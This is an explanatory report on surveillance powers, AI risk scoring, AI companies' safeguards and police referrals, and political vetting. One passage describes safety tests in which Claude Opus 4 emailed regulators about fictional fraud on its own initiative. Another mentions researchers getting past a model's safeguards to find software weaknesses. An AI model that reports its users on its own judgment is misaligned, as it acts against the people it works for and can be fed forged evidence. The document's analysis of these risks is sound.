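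In Minnesota, prosecutors charged 15 people linked to a protest group with conspiracy and assault. Melinda Haas, a scholar of national security law, writes in Katie Couric Media's *Inside the Little-Known Tool the Trump Administration Is Using* that the 94-page indictment cited an "I'm Antifa!" sweatshirt, a bullhorn and a devil emoji. She adds that judges there have dismissed roughly half of similar federal cases for lack of evidence, and that right-wing extremists have caused most deaths from domestic terrorism, although left-wing violence has risen over the past decade. In Minneapolis, the Department of Homeland Security used NSPM-7 to justify monitoring activists with undercover powers normally reserved for drug and money-laundering cases, Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) reports. The Patriot Act's secret searches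 had similarly spread from terrorism cases to drug cases.

### Powers that shrank

Some security powers have become weaker with time. From 2001, an anti-terrorism law let British police stop and search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. In 2003 police used this power on a student and a journalist near a protest against an arms fair in London. Both sued, and in January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. Police made about 100,000 such searches in the year to March 2010, and none led to an arrest for terrorism. The government suspended the power that summer and later replaced it with a much narrower one, which police have hardly used.

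In the United States, Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, after an official oversight board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference against a terrorist threat to the country. The section of the Patriot Act used to authorize the collection had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

In these cases and in Bond's, people outside the agency could find out what it was doing and object before judges or legislators it did not control. The government also lost little by backing down, since the searches caught no terrorists and Pennsylvania could prosecute an assault on its own. Both conditions may be missing when a government wants to exclude a popular rival, because it would lose a great deal by backing down and would have a strong reason to choose the judges.

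A court victory can also be temporary. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, declared the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, a terrorist organisation by executive order. He accused it of ties to Hamas, which it denies. A federal court blocked the order because it probably violated free speech, so the legislature passed a law creating a formal procedure for such designations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *CAIR-Foundation, Inc. v. DeSantis* (2026), officials told CAIR on 18 September 2026 that they intended to designate it, and the governor and his cabinet did so eleven days later, at a meeting where its lawyer had no chance to speak. The court then partly blocked the new law and the designations before they took effect.

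### Counting every use of a power

These cases cannot show how often powers spread, because people mostly write about the powers that did and rarely about those that went unused for decades. A fair count would follow every security power that a legislature granted in some period, used or not, from the day it was granted.

The American figures on secret searches come close to what is needed, because the law requires judges to report the offence behind every warrant. But according to the Administrative Office of the US Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, this duty began only with fiscal year 2007. The reports therefore omit the power's first five years, and nobody can tell from them whether the share for terrorism fell over time or was tiny from the start.

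Counting uses by their official purpose would still miss changes in what officials call terrorism. British statistics put the arrest of a pensioner holding a placard in the same category as the arrest of a man with a bomb, so every arrest over Palestine Action counts as a use of terrorism law against terrorism. The reports would also have to record what each person had done, whether a court convicted them, and whether they belonged to a group that opposed the government.

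People could use such figures to judge a promise that a test for malevolence will be used only for forty posts. Suppose researchers followed sixty powers for twenty years. The promise would deserve some trust if fifty of those powers were still used mainly for the acts that had justified them, but very little if forty had spread to other uses, and had spread fastest to use against the government's critics.

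## AI risk scores for individuals and the laws against them

A Fitness Board that relies on interviews can examine only as many people as its assessors have time for, which helps confine it to a few posts. Software largely removes that limit. An individual risk score is a number or category, usually computed from data, that predicts how dangerous a person will be. Once a government has the data, scoring a whole country costs little more than scoring forty candidates. Supporters hope that scores will also be fairer, since a computer can't get tired or take offence at the manner of an opposition lawyer like Irena Vos.

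### How a score is built

Whoever builds a score has to make five choices, and politics can influence each of them.

| Choice | Example | How politics can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Police files, posts, bank transfers | Police keep thicker files on groups they distrust |
| Outcome to predict | An arrest for violence within two years | Arrests depend on where police look |
| Model | A weight for each fact about a person | Union membership can stand in for opinions |
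| Threshold | The top 1 per cent | A minister can lower it before an election |
| Action | A visit, a refusal, detention | The same score can lead to help or to prison |

The choice of which outcome to predict is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 dockworkers and 100 of 10,000 farmers assault someone in a year. Police watch the docks closely, so they arrest 60 of the violent dockworkers but only 20 of the violent farmers. A model that learns from these arrests will rate dockworkers as three times as dangerous as farmers. Developers usually check the scores against the next year's arrests, but this won't expose the mistake because those arrests follow the same pattern. If the police then send more officers to the docks, the scores will seem to become more accurate. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has assaulted them would be a better check, since they don't depend on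 the police.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities collect data on everyone and feed it into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app to find out what it recorded and what it treated as suspicious. The researchers had no password, so they could not see the central system or its data.

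The app had fields for details as small as the colour of a person's car. It prompted officials to investigate people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to somebody else, or left their home district without permission. It also marked 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and listed avoiding the front door as a warning sign. Most of these criteria mention neither religion nor ethnicity, but the people held in the mass detentions were Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

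Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules, although the government advertised it as sophisticated. Under one rule, for example, officials were to investigate if the driver of a car was not its registered owner. The rest took a lot of human work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people in their homes. The software made those officials easier to direct. The app also scored them on how well they carried out their tasks, which made it harder for a reluctant official to do nothing unnoticed.

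According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the political camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. China's government cites real attacks, such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and says its systems target terrorists precisely. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), which draws on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees, concludes that the programme selects people arbitrarily.

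### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police had the more defensible aim of reducing shootings. In March 2013 they gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model had rated as likely to be murdered. The model used two facts about each person: how many people arrested alongside him had later been killed, and how many had themselves been arrested alongside someone who was later killed.

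*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the Chicago police's list with similar people who were not on it. Three of the 426 were killed within a year. People on the list were more than 200 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but over 99 per cent of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were not on it. Being on the list did not measurably change anyone's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides fell after the list was introduced, but the decline had started months earlier.

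The list's one measurable effect on gun cases was that people on it were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure rests on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. Commanders had received almost no guidance about what to do with the names. The police told Saunders and colleagues that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Within about a year, police were using a forecast of who might need protection to find suspects, which required no change to the model.

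Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor offence and without a conviction, but gunshot victims with no arrests did not. Federal grants for developing the models totalled $3.8 million, or less than $10 per person scored.

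The police did not update the scores for almost two and a half years. One commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16 per cent were confirmed members in the department's data. Police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received some. People who had received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

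The model seems to have improved. Its developers said that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That might be accurate enough for offering someone a job or counselling. But neither the police nor the RAND Corporation, which had evaluated the first version, evaluated versions two to five. The police ended the programme in November 2019. Nobody has shown that the police used it against political opponents. Chicago's experience is better evidence of how far a score can spread through carelessness alone.

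### A British project and American visa checks

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the British Ministry of Justice's "Homicide Prediction Project", which the ministry had by then renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The project's researchers used police and probation records to look for people likely to kill. An agreement with Greater Manchester Police listed markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which were expected to have significant predictive power. Statewatch said the records included people without convictions, such as victims of domestic abuse. The ministry denied this and said the project was only for research. It had not yet published any results, so outsiders could not judge how well the model worked.

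An American programme is closer to political screening. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Even careful human readers find it hard to distinguish support for Hamas from anger at Israel's conduct in Gaza, and a student who loses a visa may have to leave before anyone corrects a mistake. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government's wider campaign to arrest and deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

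### Reading character from text and faces

A score for malevolence would have to infer character from what people write or how they look. In a 2024 experiment, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate ordinary traits, such as extraversion, from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire answers. If scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate would correctly rank two people on a trait about 59 times in 100. Of the people it placed in the top 1 per cent, only about one in twenty would belong there.

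Newer models are much more capable and may do better. But researchers usually check such estimates against self-rated questionnaires, which people can fake. Researchers have studied dark traits less. In 2012, Chris Sumner and colleagues tried to predict them from the Twitter accounts of 2,927 people. They concluded that their models might be useful for following trends in large groups but were probably unsuitable for judging individuals.

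Predictions from faces are more worrying, because software may detect a candidate's politics more easily than her character. A Board that bought a "callousness detector" might get software that picks out opposition voters. In 2020 Alexander Kachur and colleagues used selfies to predict personality, and their software ranked pairs of people correctly 58 per cent of the time. In 2021 Michal Kosinski reported that facial recognition software could tell a liberal from a conservative in 72 per cent of pairs, and in 69 per cent when both people had the same age, sex and ethnicity. The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

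### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some scores. The bans have applied since February 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the bans phrase by phrase. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

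The ban on social scoring applies only if three conditions are all met:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system. Companies and public bodies both count.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics. A single rating in one setting usually falls outside the ban.
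3. The score leads to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

One of the guidelines' examples is a town that scores its residents' trustworthiness, partly on whether they return library books late or volunteer too little, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The ban still applies when an official makes the final decision, if the score played a sufficiently important part in that decision.

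A separate ban covers AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their personal data. Predicting terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be illegal. The police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact, because the European Commission wants any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". But they may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a suspect's attempts to buy guns online. Predictions about places, companies and minor administrative offences also remain legal, as do most checks that businesses run to protect themselves.

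Chicago's first list would be a hard case under the second ban. Its designers could have argued that the ban did not apply because the list predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill. However, under the guidelines, misuse of a system counts as use, and officers who searched the list for suspects treated it as a prediction of crime.

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a company working for an intelligence agency can benefit from it, but a police force using the same software for ordinary crime cannot. The Court of Justice describes threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures. Russian prosecutors accused Navalny's foundation of destabilising the country, and a European government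 could say the same of its opponents. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but this limit helps only if somebody finds out about a secret system and challenges it.

Anyone who breaks the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million, or for companies up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government likely to persecute its critics can spare its own agencies from fines. The guidelines say courts and regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

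### Screening election candidates under the Act

Suppose that the republic with the Fitness Board belongs to the EU. The Board buys an AI system that estimates each candidate's callousness from ten years of posts and purchases, then bars the highest scorers. The social-scoring ban probably applies, because the system infers personality from behaviour over a long period, and Vos loses her candidacy over data from friendships and shopping, which have nothing to do with standing for parliament. The ban on predicting crime probably does not apply, because callousness is not an offence.

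The government's best defence would be a new law that specifies the Board's purpose and the data it may use. The guidelines exempt evaluations that serve a specific legitimate purpose under EU and national law, provided the treatment is justified and proportionate. The government would struggle to persuade an independent court that barring a candidate for her personality is proportionate, especially when most people flagged by a test for a rare trait may be harmless. Other designs would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

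| Design | Probable result under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| AI scores ten years of posts and purchases | Banned as social scoring |
| The same system predicts bribe-taking | Banned as social scoring and as crime prediction |
| AI analyses one interview held for the purpose | Unclear, because it is a single assessment with relevant data |
| AI searches court records for corruption convictions | Allowed, because the facts are relevant and verifiable |
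| Psychologists fill in a paper checklist | Allowed, because no AI is involved |
| The security service scores candidates solely for national security | Outside the Act, if the courts accept the purpose |

Constitutional law might still stop any of these. But the AI Act would not apply to the original Board, whose assessors used interviews and a psychopathy checklist. The Act bans AI from doing on a large scale much of what a committee may still do by hand. This is reasonable if the main danger is easy mass scoring, but it does little to protect an opposition leader, since a persecutor may need to exclude only one person.

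### Other legal systems

Few other places have comparable bans. Since January 2026 Texas has forbidden government agencies to use AI for social scoring, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Elsewhere people mostly rely on older rights. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not see how the company had calculated it. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not be the deciding factor in the sentence. Germany's Constitutional Court was stricter in 2023, finding that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to mine personal data.

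A ban does little unless courts can enforce it. Human Rights Watch believes that many, perhaps all, of the surveillance practices it describes in Xinjiang violate Chinese law as well as international law, but without independent judges or a free press, nobody there could make the authorities stop.

### The case for scores that outsiders can check

Defenders of scores can reply that police officers and assessors have always judged who is dangerous, and that their hunches are much harder to examine. Auditors can rerun a model with the suspect's race or party changed, which they can't do with an officer's intuition. Chicago partly supports this argument, because the police there had recorded who was on the first list, which let researchers measure how little it achieved. Saunders and colleagues also cite earlier research that found statistical predictions more reliable than subjective ones,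 though only moderately accurate.

An audit helps only if outsiders can carry it out in time. When RAND published its evaluation of Chicago's first model, the police said they were already using the fifth. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list only after a long legal battle. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that any future programme treat arrests and convictions differently, restrict who can see the scores, monitor how people use them, and evaluate accuracy continuously. Two more conditions seem necessary for a score with political consequences: the people scored should learn their score and the reasons for it early enough to appeal, and auditors whom the government did not choose should be able to test every version before anyone uses it.

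Even then, checking a prediction's accuracy does not show whether a government should make it. If the Board asked for a model that predicts who will organise a strike, an honest engineer could build one, and a careful auditor might confirm that it works equally well for dockworkers and farmers.

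## AI safeguards against dangerous users and who controls them

AI companies already judge the people who use their products, without needing a new law. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the company can refuse, close the account or call the police. Such safeguards keep dangerous abilities away from some malevolent people. They also give a few companies, and any government that can pressure them, a say in who may use the strongest AI.

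### How a company decides whom to trust

The first check usually concerns the request more than the person. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about hacking or biology, for example, an older and weaker model answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic knew the classifiers would catch many harmless requests, but thought missing a dangerous one would be worse. It also began keeping conversations with its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

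People who repeatedly break an AI company's rules can lose their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, the company also bans accounts created in places it does not serve, which could include a dissident's home country. Anthropic's own Safeguards team hears appeals, and the company warns that replies are slow. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which software flags an account, reviewers consider the context, and the company itself reviews any appeal.

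Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must also prove who they are by photographing a passport or other official document, and they may have to take a selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores the pictures, and Anthropic shares them with authorities only when the law requires it. The check links a critic's real name to an account that might otherwise have been anonymous, and the legal limit on sharing offers little protection when the critic's own government writes the law.

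The strictest checks apply to the strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but Mythos requires approval. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The middle tier is for organisations that test computer systems by attacking them with permission, and is limited to 75 users per organisation. The top tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications "in collaboration with the US government".

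Applicants for the middle tier must supply evidence such as professional certificates or a record of published work. Such a requirement is harder to turn against a critic than a psychopathy score is, because an outsider can check whether a certificate is genuine. But it will still admit a callous applicant who has good certificates, and it may exclude a conscientious newcomer who has none.

| Step | What the company must judge | Where a user can appeal | How a government could press |
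|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Which topics are too dangerous | The company, by sending feedback | Ask the company to add a topic |
| Closed account | Whether someone broke the rules | The company's safety team | Complain about a particular user |
| Identity check | Who must prove their identity | The company's help desk | Demand the records by legal order |
| Access to stronger models | Who has a good enough reason | The company, by reapplying after seven days | Object to an applicant, or restrict the whole model |
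| Referral to police | Whether violence is likely | Nowhere obvious, since the user may never find out | Threaten to punish companies for missed cases |

Every appeal in the table goes back to the company that made the decision. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw approved access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A user might be able to sue, but a court case would take far longer than a strike or an election campaign.

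### Referrals to police after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June, after software flagged it and staff reviewed it. The law firm Edelson's article *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees saw the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule was to refer users to police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

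O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened this rule some months earlier. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have reported the account. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, because the killer had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

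OpenAI made these promises under pressure from Canada's government, which The Logic reported was threatening legislation unless the company changed. In May, OpenAI employees warned that the company was still failing to report violent threats, according to press reports listed in AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026).

A looser rule may well save lives, but it also sends the police more conversations from harmless people. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. If software flags 900 of the planners and one in a thousand of everyone else, it flags about 100,000 harmless people.

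| Rule for reviewers | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refer 80% of flagged planners and 1% of flagged harmless people | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Loose: refer 90% and 5% | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |

The loose rule finds 90 more planners and reports 4,000 more harmless people. Many citizens would accept that trade if the police only visited and asked a few questions, but it is worse if the police keep the transcripts. After the strike in which two dockworkers died, the opposition leader Irena Vos might type, "The minister is going to pay for this." A reviewer who has never met her must guess whether she means a lawsuit, an election defeat or an assassination. If the reviewer wrongly decides she is threatening violence, the government would get her private conversations.

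Anthropic seems to have widened its discretion too. In 2025 it exempted emergencies that might lead to imminent injury or death from its limits on sharing users' data with governments. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports that since July 2026 Anthropic's consumer policy has let it inform the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. The experiment with paid forensic experts suggests that good faith is a weak safeguard against bias.

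Governments also request user data themselves. OpenAI received 309 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 209 cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026. These totals leave out users OpenAI reports on its own initiative. Outsiders would need to know how many people the company referred, how many the police found dangerous, and what happened to the rest to judge the new referral rule.

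### Harmless people who get blocked

The best-documented mistakes concern security researchers and biologists. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude about new settings in a common programming tool and getting an error about forbidden hacking content. Another researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked one morning and approved by the afternoon. Approval can be quick for someone willing to apply under their own name, but Anthropic expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" (*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*).

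When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, including patients' questions about laboratory results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Work on viruses, poisons and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model. Scientists who wanted more access had to wait for a programme that Anthropic was setting up with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

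None of this was political persecution. The classifiers reacted to topics, so they inconvenienced the government's supporters and critics alike, and most people they blocked still got an answer from a weaker model. Journalists and activists probably run into the same blocks, since a reporter investigating spyware asks much the same questions as a security researcher. But reporters are less likely to have a security certificate and may not want to tell a company what they are investigating.

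Auditors could test the classifiers for political bias with matched requests, as they could test AI raters, but they would also have to check whether answers were changed without users' knowledge. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes Anthropic's policy as allowing the company to "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks the rules. Users can complain about a refusal, but they may never know that an answer was modified.

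### Models that report their users

An AI agent with access to email could also report people without waiting for the company's staff. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model did this. In one, it worked for a fictional drug company, found evidence that managers had falsified clinical trial results, and emailed regulators. Testers had given it the necessary tools and instructions that encouraged bold action, so the result doesn't show that models often do this in ordinary use.

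An agent like this could expose a ruthless executive whose human staff were too frightened to speak, but it could also ruin an innocent one. Anthropic warned that a model might act on incomplete or misleading information, and an enemy could deliberately supply such information. Anyone able to put a few forged invoices in Vos's union files could get her own software to report her for fraud, whereas a human bookkeeper might ask her about the invoices first.

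### Two disputes with the US government

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department replied that it had no intention of using Claude for either, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use their tools. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

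On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* notes that defence contractors also had to look for alternatives. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeal court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

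The department had a reasonable point, because voters can't remove the head of an AI company who decides what the army may do. It was also free to buy from another company. But the label went well beyond ending a contract, because it pressured other companies to drop Anthropic.

The government had wanted looser limits on its own use of AI in February, but by June it wanted tighter limits on everyone else's. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone.

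The government cited national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the danger, and that the same standard would stop nearly every company from releasing new models. Anthropic's tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

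*Fable's return and fallout* reports that by 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw "significant progress" in the negotiations, and some American organisations got Mythos back. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the method Amazon had found but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

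Officials who hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have good reason to act before they know how serious the breach is. Nobody has shown that the officials meant to punish Anthropic or silence any user. But the order took effect immediately, without public evidence, against a company that had been fighting the same administration in court, so outsiders could not rule out a political motive. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models if it uses a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

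A less scrupulous government could use the same power to ask for a different classifier, such as one that treats advice on organising a port strike as a national security threat. A company that had just gone almost three weeks without its best product would find it hard to refuse.

### Restricted models and open ones

Critics of restricted access argue that it entrenches the firms and states that already have the strongest AI. Anthropic and the US government together decide who may use Claude for the most sensitive security work, and in June one letter from Washington cut off users worldwide. Anthropic's classifiers also look for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into competing models. Anthropic says it does this because developers in authoritarian countries might release the copies without safeguards, but blocking these attempts also protects the company from competitors.

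Anybody can download an open model and run it on their own computer. No minister can have Vos's union cut off from it, and no company can read what she types. But nobody can cut off a poisoner either, and many millions of users may well include a few of the people Bostrom fears. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that is not available elsewhere.

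Restricting access to a model does the most good when the model can do something that no freely available system can, and when the harm would be enormous, as with biological weapons. It did little in the Amazon case, because people could have found the same software weaknesses with other models, including one from China. Even when restriction works, it mainly delays misuse until other developers catch up. It also does nothing about malevolent people among those who control access. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts it, an AI "aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia".

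Developers can also remove material from a model's training data before the model has any users. The same essay warns that this filtering would let them censor whatever they dislike. Leaving out instructions for growing a dangerous virus is a fairly narrow choice. Leaving out fanatical writing would require somebody to decide whether to include William Lloyd Garrison's attacks on slavery, which Senator Calhoun would have wanted excluded. Users can see when a model refuses a request, but they are unlikely to notice that a book is missing from its training data. Making the model open would not help them much, since every downloaded copy would have the same gap.

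## Institutional safeguards against partisan abuse

An AI company's own staff usually hear appeals from the users it bans. Soviet dissidents could appeal only to psychiatrists who worked for the state that had confined them. Other institutions that judge people have resisted partisan control better. Nobody has yet run a personality test for national leaders, so the closest precedents are security clearances, the vetting of election candidates, and the screening of officials who had served a communist dictatorship.

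### Clearances from Oppenheimer to Zaid

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to revoke his security clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, an old enemy of Oppenheimer, chose the three-member panel that heard the case. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed Strauss reports of his talks with his lawyers. The panel had read secret files that those lawyers could not see. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against him. The commission upheld the result four to one, citing "fundamental defects in his 'character'".

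According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance*, the character defects held against Oppenheimer were essentially his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. That is a little too kind to him, because he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the Atomic Energy Commission already knew about the lie when it cleared him in 1947. His opinions had become more inconvenient since then, and "character" was a vague enough criterion to include them.

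In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision to revoke his security clearance. Wellerstein (2022) recalls in *Oppenheimer* that earlier efforts to overturn the decision had failed. Granholm objected to the process as unfair but did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

Procedures had improved long before that. In 1959 the Supreme Court sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance, and therefore his job, based on statements from informants he could not question. Employees of defence contractors now normally get a written Statement of Reasons and a chance to answer it.

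In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of 15 named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. No agency assessed whether Zaid was a security risk. The director of national intelligence announced the revocations on social media and agreed in an interview that they had been "fun". That December, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order as it applied to Zaid, finding that his work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for revoking his clearance (*Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). Four other judges had already ruled for law firms that Trump had similarly punished.

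These victories depend on the distinction between an agency's methods and its judgement. Since 1988 American courts have generally refused to second-guess an agency's judgement that someone is a security risk, because judges lack the expertise to make that prediction. They will still consider whether the agency's methods were lawful. Zaid won because the government had skipped the assessment. If an agency had held a proper hearing and then treated his choice of clients as a sign of disloyalty, he might well have lost. In April 2026 an appeal court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a former Homeland Security employee, who said his clearance had stalled because he had complained of discrimination (Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026)). Judges might defer to a finding of malevolence in the same way, since it would also be an expert prediction.

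The government appealed against the Zaid ruling. It has a serious argument that the constitution leaves access to secrets to the president, which the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026) summarises. But Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* that the government's lawyer went further, telling the appeal judges that no court could review a revocation for any reason, even if the president had acted because of someone's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The judges had planned 20 minutes for each side but kept the lawyers for more than two hours, according to The Texas Lawbook.

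Zaid got his access back in January 2026. In August the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had criticised Trump and questioned how quickly engineers had modified a jet from Qatar for the president's use. A spokesman posted on social media that Kendall had disclosed classified information. Zaid, now Kendall's lawyer, told Military Times that the Pentagon had not specified the information or sent a Statement of Reasons (*Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026). Disclosing classified information would be a good reason to revoke a clearance, but Kendall denies doing so and cannot rebut an accusation without details.

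### Candidate vetting in Iran and Hong Kong

Iran's Guardian Council decides who may stand for president, parliament and the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader. The supreme leader appoints six of the Guardian Council's twelve members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Islamic Republic of Iran’s Power Centers*. The chief justice, whom he also appoints, nominates the other six, and parliament approves them. The supreme leader therefore helps choose the people who vet candidates for the Assembly, which oversees him. PBS News' *Inside Iran's succession process* reports that in 2024 the Guardian Council barred former president Hassan Rouhani from standing for the Assembly. Two years later, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

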